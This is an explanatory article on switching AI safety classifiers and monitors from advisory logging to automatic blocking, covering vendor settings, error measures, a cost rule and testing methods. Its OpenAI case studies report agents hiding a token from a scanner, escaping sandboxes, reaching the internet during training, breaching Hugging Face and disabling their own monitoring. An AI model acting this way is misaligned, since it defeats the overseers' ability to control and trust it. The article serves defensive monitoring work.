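# Moving an automated safety classifier from advisory use to enforcement

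## What advisory and enforcing use mean

A safety classifier is a model that scores how dangerous a request, output or action is and compares the score with a threshold. Companies place these classifiers around larger AI systems, including chatbots and coding agents, to catch problems such as requests for help with violence, attempts to hijack an agent and leaks of personal data. The system's operator separately chooses what happens after the classifier flags something. In advisory use, the operator logs the verdict, displays it or sends it to a reviewer, but the verdict changes nothing by itself. In enforcing use, the verdict automatically triggers a block, reroute, pause or termination.

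An operator can switch the same classifier from advisory to enforcing use after a trial. While the classifier only advises, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or goes unread in a log, but once it enforces, a false alarm denies a user an answer or stops an agent halfway through a job.

### From a score to an action

A safety classifier gives an input a score, and comparing that score with a threshold produces a verdict, which leads to an action. The input can be a user's message or other content. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, attach classifiers at four points: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

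Some classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and others return a coarse band such as "medium". The bands of two products may measure different things. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filtering service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports confidence, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to a category such as violence. Microsoft's content filters report severity, which is how bad the content is. A mild insult can have high confidence and low severity, in which case a threshold of "medium" would catch it in Bedrock but not in Microsoft's filters.

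Suppose a school runs a chemistry tutor built on a language model, and a student asks which household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed. The student may want to avoid the gas or to make it, and the question alone doesn't show which. The classifier returns a score of 0.74, which is above the school's threshold of 0.70, so the verdict is a flag, but nothing has happened to the student yet.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check but does not block, pass or redact anything. The customer sets the threshold and writes the code that responds. AWS's examples include blocking, retrying, showing a warning and routing the content to human review. One school could therefore log the student's question while another refuses it, even if both use the same classifier and threshold and get the same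 score.

### The range of actions

The table shows how each of the main options handles the student's question. The options are ordered from weakest to strongest by what happens to the flagged request itself.

| Action | What the student gets | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The normal answer | Advisory |
| Warn the user | The normal answer, with a notice | Advisory |
| Warn the model | An answer that the model wrote after reading a warning | Disputed |
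| Send to a human reviewer | The normal answer; a person reads the exchange later | Advisory, if the reviewer really decides |
| Act later on the account | The normal answer now, perhaps a suspension later | Advisory if a person decides, enforcing if a count of flags triggers it |
| Reroute | An answer from a less capable model | Enforcing |
| Hold for approval | Nothing until a person releases the request | Enforcing |
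| Block | A refusal or an error message | Enforcing |

Action on the account falls between advisory and enforcing use only because the flagged request still goes through. It can be the most serious consequence for the customer. Microsoft warns Azure customers that they may lose access to its models if abuse is recurring or severe, or if they fail to address it.

Some products also offer masking, which replaces a name or an email address with a tag and lets the rest of the text through. Masking is mild, but it counts as enforcing use because the classifier's verdict alone changes what the user receives.

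### Where advisory use ends

Whether a use is advisory or enforcing usually depends on what happens to a flagged request when nobody is available to read the verdict. If the request goes through like any other, the use is advisory. If it is refused, sent to a weaker model or held indefinitely, the use is enforcing. Holding a request for approval therefore counts as enforcing even though a human makes the final decision, because the verdict stops the request until the human releases it.

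The test doesn't clearly settle whether a warning is advisory or enforcing when the system inserts it into the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a probe that works this way alongside a classifier that blocks.) There is a fair argument that the warning is advisory, because the model can read it and still explain to the student which cleaners to keep apart. It could also count as enforcement, because no person chose to intervene and the student may get a less detailed answer or a refusal purely because of the flag.

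Whether a warning to the model is advisory or enforcing depends largely on its wording and on how the model responds. If the warning notes that the question may concern toxic gases, the model can still answer or refuse. If it instructs the model to refuse, and the model obeys nearly every time, the warning effectively blocks the request. An operator can find out which kind it has built by running the same flagged requests with and without the warning and comparing the answers. Even a mild warning may well affect what users see, so this arrangement is not a shadow run, which is advisory use on live traffic where the system records what the classifier would have done without affecting users.

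The same difficulty arises when human reviewers, rather than a model, almost always agree with the classifier. Suppose reviewers decide whether to suspend accounts, and they uphold 99 of every 100 flags. The classifier may nearly always be right, or the reviewers may have a long queue and have learned to click "confirm". The agreement rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the operator can add harmless items with flags attached to the queue and count how many the reviewers release. If they release few, the classifier is in practice making the decisions, and the operator should require the same evidence for it as for enforcing use.

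### Timing and strictness

A check that runs late can still enforce, though people often confuse whether a check enforces with when it runs. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter a streamed answer. In the default synchronous setting, the service scans each piece before sending it. In the asynchronous setting, it sends the pieces at once and scans them in the background, so the user may see some harmful text before the service blocks the rest. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar option, in which the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, and advises customers to build their own way to remove text already on the screen.

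Both of those late checks enforce. An early check can be advisory, as when an operator scores a request before the model responds and only logs the result. Late checks are attractive because they save time. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. With a chatbot, a late check means the user sees a few sentences they should not have seen. With an agent, the harm can be much greater, because a verdict that arrives after the agent has deleted a file can stop the next command but not restore the file.

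Strictness, which determines how much the classifier flags, is also separate from the mode, which determines what happens after a flag. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which the customer has set the violence filter to HIGH and the action to NONE. HIGH is the strictest level, at which even a low-confidence match counts. The service reports that it detected violence with low confidence, then does nothing. This classifier is very strict but advisory, while a filter that blocks only the most severe content is lenient but enforcing.

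Strictness labels can mean opposite things at different vendors. At AWS, HIGH is the strictest filter strength. At Microsoft, the setting names the lowest severity that the filter catches, so Low is the strictest, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Microsoft's newer overview of guardrails labels Low "least restrictive", although it also describes Low as flagging everything from low severity upwards. Anyone who copies a setting from one product to another should check what it flags rather than rely on its label.

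### Measuring the errors

Moving the threshold changes how many harmless requests the classifier flags and how many harmful ones it misses. Switching between advisory and enforcing use changes the consequences of each error but not the error rates, at least on the same traffic. The invented figures below illustrate both effects for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
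|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

These counts yield five measures:

- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 278 of 10,000, or 2.78%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
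- The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag: 20 of 100, or 20%. Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate, here 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

The false-positive rate and precision both reflect the same 198 mistakes but use different denominators, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 2% while a reviewer truthfully complains that seven flags in ten are wrong. The gap between the two measures widens as harmful traffic gets rarer, which the section on how much evidence is enough covers.

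Only the flag rate can be read directly from a log. To measure precision, someone has to judge whether the flagged items, or a sample of them, were harmful. The miss rate is harder to obtain because the missed items are among the 9,722 unflagged ones, which nobody had a reason to review. An operator who cites a low flag rate as evidence of few false alarms is confusing flag rate with precision, and the flag rate doesn't measure misses either.

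In the table's example, all 10,000 requests go through in advisory use, including the 100 harmful ones, unless a reviewer steps in. With blocking on, the classifier stops 80 harmful requests and denies answers to 198 people with harmless requests, while 20 harmful requests still go through. In the review queue with 99% agreement, staff would overturn about three of the 278 flags, so at least 195 of the 198 false alarms would stand.

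### The settings in three cloud products

Microsoft, AWS and Google each sell filters with an advisory and an enforcing setting. The names differ, and so do the defaults.

| Product | Advisory setting | Enforcing setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Annotate | Annotate and block | Blocks at medium severity and above in the four harm categories |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Detect (NONE in the code) | Block; Mask for sensitive information | None named in AWS's guide to the options |
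| Google Model Armor, templates | Inspect only | Inspect and block | Inspect and block |
| Google Model Armor, floor settings | Inspect only | Inspect and block violations | Inspect only, when the operator adds Google's agent platform from the command line |

Microsoft's service can return annotations, which are labels that accompany the answer. For several detectors, including the one for attempts to override a model's instructions, one field shows whether the classifier detected something and another shows whether the service filtered it. A result of "detected: true, filtered: false" indicates advisory use. In the older Foundry portal, this setting is named "Annotate only".

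Microsoft's customers start in enforcing use. By default, Microsoft applies a medium threshold to hate, sexual, violent and self-harm content in prompts and answers, and a request that crosses it returns an error naming the category. Switching to advisory use can be difficult. Under the older portal's rules, any customer can choose to have attacks on the model's instructions and copyrighted or public-code material annotated without being blocked, but needs Microsoft's approval to do the same for the four harm categories. Only "managed customers" could apply for that approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Microsoft does not offer the Annotate option for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview.

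A customer without approval can still make partial use of the classifier as advisory. Every customer may raise the blocking threshold to high severity, and Microsoft can return annotations even for severity levels the customer has exempted from blocking. The customer then blocks high-severity content and collects advisory verdicts on the low and medium levels, where most of the doubt about a stricter threshold would lie.

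AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced detect mode in April 2025 as a way to preview what a set of filters would do before a customer deploys them. AWS advises customers to look for false positives and false negatives in this mode, adjust the filters, and only then change the action to BLOCK or ANONYMIZE (masking). Customers set the action for prompts and answers separately, so a guardrail can block one while staying in detect mode for the other.

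Running a filter in detect-only mode is also different from turning it off. AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig*, the reference page for word filters, lists separate settings for the action and the evaluation. When the action is NONE, the filter still runs and reports its results. Disabling evaluation stops the filter from running, so AWS doesn't charge for it and the response contains no result. A team that disabled evaluation by mistake while trying to gather evidence would have an empty record, which could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier never raises false alarms.

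Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for Gemini models. Operators can configure it with templates, which apply to the requests that name them, or with floor settings, which set a minimum for a whole project. Both have the same advisory and enforcing settings, but their defaults differ. When an operator uses the command line to add the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (still called Vertex AI in the commands) to the floor settings, screening starts in inspect-only mode, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* lists inspect and block as the default for a template with no stated enforcement type. Its *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* gives the same default for templates created in the web console.

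An operator could thus believe that a project is blocking when it is only inspecting, or the reverse. A template in a request also overrides the floor settings, so the operator has to check both to know which mode applies to that request. Inspect-only mode is of little use without Cloud Logging, Google's logging service, because no one can view the screening results without it.

The blocking setting also does not guarantee that Model Armor has checked every request. If the service is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region, Google Cloud skips the screening and lets the request continue. This behavior, known as failing open, keeps the application running during an outage, but the classifier blocks nothing until the outage ends.

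## Choosing the mode to start in

A new classifier comes with a default mode set by the vendor, but the vendor doesn't know how much a wrong block or an ignored flag would harm a particular operator. The operator can choose a starting mode by comparing the expected harm of letting a flagged item through with the expected harm of blocking it.

### The cost rule

Four quantities go into the comparison:

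- p is the probability that a flagged item is harmful. Averaged over all flagged items, this is the classifier's precision.
- H is the harm that follows if a harmful item goes through and nobody intervenes.
- a is the share of that harm that advisory review would still prevent.
- C is the cost of a false block, which is a block on a harmless item.

H and C can be in dollars or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

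Suppose the classifier flags an item in advisory use. The item is harmful with probability p, and review prevents a share a of the harm, so (1−a)H remains. The expected cost of letting the item through is p(1−a)H. If the classifier blocks the item instead, the operator loses nothing on a harmful item and loses C on a harmless one, which has probability 1−p. The expected cost of blocking is (1−p)C. Blocking is therefore better when

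p(1−a)H > (1−p)C

The two sides are equal at the break-even value of p, which is C / (C + (1−a)H).

With invented values of H = 5,000, a = 0.6 and C = 5, the harm left after review is 2,000, so the break-even p is 5 / 2,005, or about 0.25%. An a of 0.6 could mean that reviewers reach 80% of the harmful items in time and prevent three quarters of the harm from those items. Blocking has the lower expected loss when more than about one flag in 400 is right. The classifier in the earlier example of 10,000 requests had a precision of about 29%, more than 100 times the break-even.

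The break-even p is low enough to allow a classifier that is wrong 399 times in 400 because of the assumption that one harmful item is as bad as 1,000 false blocks. The table shows the break-even p for other values of a and C, with H still at 5,000.

| Share of harm that review prevents (a) | C = 5 | C = 50 | C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 50% |
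| 0.99 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |

When C is 5, improving review from useless to fairly good (a from 0 to 0.6) raises the break-even only two and a half times. Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the break-even about ninefold, because the remaining harm falls from 500 to 50. Review is therefore a strong reason for advisory use only when it catches nearly everything in time. The cost of a false block has a steadier effect, since multiplying C by ten raises the break-even roughly tenfold while the break-even is small.

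A classifier with a precision of 29% should block in nine of the table's twelve cells. The other three all combine good review with expensive false blocks. An operator who isn't sure of H can try other values in the same way. If H were 500 instead of 5,000, the break-even in the original example would be about 2.4%, and the decision would be the same.

C depends heavily on what the classifier interrupts. A student who gets an error message can rephrase the question in a minute. A false alarm that stops a coding agent six hours into a job could waste those hours and disrupt whatever someone had planned to do with the result. The operator can lower C by choosing a milder action, such as an answer from a weaker model or a pause that a person can lift.

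Some flags may not be worth blocking even when average precision is above the break-even, because items that score just above the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than items with high scores. If 60% of flags with scores above 0.9 are right but only 2% of those between 0.70 and 0.75 are, and the break-even is 9%, the operator should block the high scores and only log the low ones. The operator should also choose the mode separately for each category of harm, since H for a leaked password is very different from H for an insult.

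### Costs outside the rule

The rule leaves out the cost of reviewers. If reading a flag costs R, then advisory use costs p(1−a)H + R per flag. With C at 5, a reviewer who also costs 5 per flag makes advisory review at least as expensive as blocking at any value of p. The operator could save the money by leaving the flags unread, but then a is zero and all the harm goes through. The cost of running the classifier matters less to this choice because the operator pays it in either mode. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to generate output.

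The cost of losing users is also missing, because C covers only a single false block. Someone who runs into three in a week may cancel a subscription, and the operator then loses much more than three times the price of one refused answer. This favors starting in advisory use, especially when the same people are likely to trigger the same mistake repeatedly, as chemists would with a classifier that flags chemistry questions.

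The rule also assumes that a block prevents all the harm from a flagged item. An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the request crossed a threshold and can reword it until it gets through. Advisory use doesn't give the attacker this signal. If blocking prevents only a share b of the harm, the left side of the rule becomes p(b−a)H. With b at 0.8 and the other values as in the original example, the break-even precision doubles to about 0.5%. If b is less than a, blocking is worse than review at any precision.

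AI agents can also work around a block, even without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. Having learned from the block what it needed to hide, the agent split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It stated in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

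### Conditions for each starting mode

An advisory start makes sense when people can undo the harm and read the flags quickly, and when the operator doesn't know how often the classifier is wrong. The first two conditions both help advisory flags limit harm. If a filter for rude product reviews misses one, a moderator can take it down an hour later with little lost. Both conditions need to hold, because being able to undo harm helps little if flags sit in a queue for a week, as does reading them quickly if the damage is permanent.

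Uncertainty about the error rates is a reason to start in advisory mode only if it could change the decision. Suppose early tests suggest that between 5% and 40% of flags are right. If the break-even point is 0.25%, blocking is better across the whole range, and a trial to narrow the range wouldn't change the starting mode. If the break-even point is 20%, either mode could be better, so an advisory period would help the operator choose.

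A classifier should usually enforce from the start when the harm is complete before anyone reads the alert, because *a* is then close to zero and advisory review only records what went wrong. Examples include an agent that deletes a database with no backup and a chatbot that gives working instructions for a weapon. Anthropic had classifiers enforcing from the launch of its Claude Fable 5 model, and its ASL-3 safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also block rather than just flag.

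Even in this situation the operator needs some evidence that p is above the break-even, because a low value of a reduces the break-even but doesn't eliminate it. When false blocks are also very harmful, as with a classifier that can shut off a hospital's systems, the operator may do better to hold back the product, or the agent's access, until tests give a usable estimate of p.

Operators can easily overestimate how reversible a harm is. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The agent spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Because people can keep using information after it is deleted,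 operators should set a low threshold for anything that releases information.

The earlier chemistry tutor example is less obvious. A teacher who reads the flag the next morning can't take back an answer about toxic gases, so a is low for the information itself. But warning labels on cleaning products give much of the same information, so H for one answer is probably small too. The teacher can also still talk to a student who asks a worrying series of questions. An advisory start seems reasonable for this tutor, though it would be hard to defend for questions about nerve agents.

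### OpenAI's advisory start

OpenAI started with advisory use when it began monitoring the coding agents its employees use. As of March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model read the full conversation after an agent's session ended, including the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor gave suspicious cases a category and severity level and alerted staff, who investigated.

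The verdict arrived after the session had ended, so it could not stop anything. The delay was also longer than 30 minutes for many of the agent's actions. If an agent leaked a file in the first hour of a six-hour session, the alert could arrive five and a half hours after the leak. The value of *a* would be close to zero for that kind of harm, but it might be high for a bad code change that a colleague could reverse the next day.

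There were few enough alerts for people to review. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of agent runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or around seven a day. Many of these came from red-teaming by OpenAI's own staff, so the counts don't give the value of p for ordinary work. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

OpenAI also said that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because any case that both the employees and the monitor missed would not show up in the comparison.

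The alerts were still useful. In one case an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious piece of code into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. A block would have stopped that attempt but might not have led anyone to the faulty instructions.

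IT Brief UK also reports that OpenAI thinks a shorter delay would make the monitor more valuable for security and could eventually let it check an agent's actions before they run. In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI had accepted a low value of a for fast harms while it learned about the monitor's errors, and hoped to move to enforcement later.

### Which of OpenAI's monitors now block

By November 2026, OpenAI had built at least three internal safeguards that could stop an agent without waiting for a person. The review that alerts staff continued alongside them.

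The earliest of the three was a monitor for a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents that included the split token and the public code submission, then restored limited access with new safeguards. It described them in July. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue. This is enforcing use because the session stays paused until the user acts.

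Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company gave no counts, and the model did not always repeat its misbehavior, so the test supports only a rough judgment. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later tuned it to cut unnecessary interruptions. Starting cautiously was easier to justify because the user could resume a wrongly paused session, so a false alarm delayed the job rather than ending it.

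For model training and testing, OpenAI relied on people to stop flagged activity. Under the procedure it described in August, the most urgent alerts page safety, security and research staff. If those staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, but the procedure is still advisory because the activity continues if no one answers the page.

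An incident on September 20 showed how much can depend on that human step. During a training run, an agent in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. An operator who estimated a from the 18 minutes it took to start a review would have been far too optimistic, because the relevant delay runs until someone stops the activity.

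A slower attack leaves more time for advisory review. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. If staff had acted on such an alert within a few hours, they could have prevented the breach without an automatic block, although the agents would already have escaped the sandbox. OpenAI ran the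 replay itself and knew which incident it was looking for.

The review of internal coding agents also got faster. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system OpenAI presented on October 29, in which an AI reviewer checks the agents' traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI was also moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. These checks still happen after the agent has acted, and people decide how to respond to serious findings. This part of the system was still advisory about a year after OpenAI began monitoring its coding agents.

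A separate safeguard, Auto-Review, does block actions by these agents. OpenAI requires it for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). After two agents weakened or removed the monitoring on their work, OpenAI updated Auto-Review in October to block attempts to turn off monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but nothing stopped either run automatically. Neither incident received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. Requiring the use of a classifier does not stop harmful actions that it fails to flag.

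The third safeguard, Control Room, covers research jobs such as training runs and evaluations. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identification number, and the system that runs the models checks with Control Room before generating output for that job. A monitoring system can stop a job without a person's approval by sending its number to Control Room, and the model then stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room is unavailable, all requests are refused, whereas Google's Model Armor lets requests through during an outage.

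The 35 seconds start when the order to stop arrives, so they don't include the time taken to detect the problem. A monitor that takes 15 minutes to detect a leak will still be too late to prevent much of the damage, however quickly Control Room acts. Automatic stopping would help most in cases like the one in September, where most of the delay came after a person had started looking.

### The cost of an advisory period

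An advisory period can be hard to defend after something goes wrong, because the operator had a warning and let the harm happen. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the classifier flagged 80 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. With the original values of H, a and C, letting all of them through costs 80 × 2,000, or 160,000, while blocking them costs 198 × 5, or 990. At 10,000 requests a day, a two-week advisory trial would cost about 2.2 million more than blocking from the start.

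Defenders of the trial can reply that the figure of 990 rests on a guess about C, the cost of a false block, and that blocking without a trial does harm that nobody counts. The log of an enforcing classifier shows 278 blocks, which can all look like successes. A person refused help with a harmless question often goes elsewhere, and a stopped agent leaves no finished work to show what was lost. If a false block costs 2,000 because it interrupts long and valuable jobs, the 198 mistakes cost 396,000, and the trial is cheaper than blocking. The two options break even when C is about 808.

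OpenAI's experience gives this worry some support. Its July monitor caused enough unnecessary interruptions that the company kept tuning it after launch. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much harm its mistakes do.

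But the reply supports counting false blocks more than it supports leaving the block off. Staff can review a sample of blocked items just as they can review a sample of flagged ones. A pause that the user can lift also gives a rough count, since each resumed session is a possible false alarm. Harm during an advisory period can also go uncounted if nobody reads the log. When a is near zero and H is large, C would have to be enormous to justify waiting, and an operator who believes it is that large should be able to name the users or jobs that would be harmed.

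The operator can also use different modes for different flags, blocking from the first day in the categories and score ranges where even a pessimistic estimate of p is above the break-even, and logging the rest. In the 10,000-request example, suppose 50 of the 80 harmful flags and only 10 of the 198 harmless ones have scores above 0.9. Blocking just those 60 would prevent 100,000 of the 160,000 in harm, and even at 2,000 each, the ten false blocks would cost 20,000. The remaining 218 flags have a precision of about 14%, which could be above or below the break-even because C could be anywhere from 5 to 2,000. An advisory trial is most useful for these flags.

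## Collecting evidence: replayed data, shadow runs and red-teaming

The cost rule depends on p, the share of flags that are correct, which is unknown for a new classifier on a new product. An operator can estimate p and the miss rate in the six steps below, running the tests that take the least work first and fixing the classifier before measuring it.

| Step | What it adds | What it leaves open |
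|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay stored conversations | A comparison of many thresholds on the same items | Behavior on current traffic |
| 2. Freeze the version and threshold | Results that all describe one classifier | How good that classifier is |
| 3. Run in shadow on live traffic | The flag rate, delay and cost under real conditions | Which flags are right |
| 4. Sample flagged and unflagged items | Material for estimating both kinds of error | Which items are harmful |
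| 5. Label the sample blind to the verdict | Precision, the false-positive rate and the miss rate | Attacks too rare to turn up in a sample |
| 6. Red-team the exact release version | How hard a determined attacker has to work | The effect on ordinary users |

### Replaying stored conversations

A replay runs saved conversations through the classifier and records what it would have flagged. The operator can repeat a replay as often as necessary, so this is the time to compare thresholds. The saved conversations must include harmful ones to count misses and ordinary ones to count false alarms.

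In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set thresholds this way for two classifiers that guard one of Anthropic's Claude models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, ruled out any that flagged too many harmless conversations, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. The limits were looser on two harder tests, at 5% on single questions from WildChat and an added 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

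A threshold set on public conversations may flag a different share of the operator's own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built next. Two of the designs it compares were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Claude's live traffic. The replay estimates were roughly the right size but overstated refusals by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. On another product, replay could understate them.

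OpenAI used a replay to test a monitor for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025. The monitor can block the models' answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about 1,000 hours of red-teaming. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking rules on those conversations and found four misses, a recall of 98.7%.

All 309 conversations were unsafe, so the test couldn't produce a false-positive rate. OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards, so the testers couldn't respond to it. OpenAI acknowledged that the result didn't cover attackers who try something new after a block, and relied on human monitoring to catch them.

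According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's later system cards, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, describe a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines only the flagged content. A replay of such a monitor has to run both tiers together, because the second never receives content that the first misses.

### Freezing the version and threshold

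After the replay, the operator should freeze everything that can change a verdict, including the classifier's weights, instructions and threshold, and the model it guards. Otherwise the false-positive rate may come from one version of the system and the attack results from another.

This happened with the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues reported results for three versions:

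| Version | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | How the researchers attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype covering several kinds of weapon | Refused about 44% | Over 3,000 hours of human red-teaming |
| Improved version with the same coverage | False-positive rate of about 1.74% | Replay of a sample of the earlier attacks |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Added 0.38 percentage points to refusals | Automated attacks |

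The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% refusal figure come from different versions of the system. The version that people attacked for thousands of hours refused nearly half of all traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The version with the low refusal rate refused over 95% of attacks in a different, automated test, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

Freezing also keeps the operator from tuning the classifier on the data later used to evaluate it. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose each pair's weights to minimize successful attacks on the test set, which makes a combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect was probably small for the combinations that mattered most, since equal weights performed almost as well.

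If the operator fixes a bug partway through, it can replay the stored conversations through the old and new versions and count the verdicts that changed. If more than a few changed, the later steps should start again.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in shadow

Anthropic tested its newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in a month-long shadow run on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two-stage system is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

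The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses Claude's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score at each token (a word or part of a word). Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

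If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, whereas the older system checked them separately. The final score is then

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

A low score from the second classifier can cancel a high one from the probe. If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, and the exchange may go through. The researchers had replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and found that a probe and an ordinary classifier tend to make different mistakes, and that together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

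The shadow run lasted from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Users would not tolerate a filter that refused 5.5% of their requests, but an unnecessary escalation uses only some computing power.

The run was also the best way to measure how much computing power the system needs, because that depends on how much real traffic the probe escalates. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, an earlier design that ran one larger classifier on all traffic. The table compares the four systems in the paper.

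| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused or flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

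### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% is a flag rate, and the 500 flags per million include any that were correct. Cunningham and colleagues also call it a refusal rate, although a classifier in a shadow run refuses nothing. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate and exclude correct flags.

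If 400 of the 500 flagged queries were harmful, precision would be 80% and the false-positive rate would be about 0.01%. If only 5 were harmful, precision would be 1% and the false-positive rate would be just under 0.05%. The log would show 500 flags in both cases, and the researchers don't report how many were right.

False alarms are a subset of flags, so when nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate. Anthropic could therefore fairly claim that the system would wrongly refuse no more than about one harmless query in 2,000. But it could not calculate precision from the flag rate, and the cost rule requires precision.

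An average over all traffic can hide a group of users who receive most of the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science requests than the ordinary classifiers did. A chemist might be refused far more often than once in 2,000 queries. Operators should report the flag rate separately for the groups most likely to be flagged by mistake.

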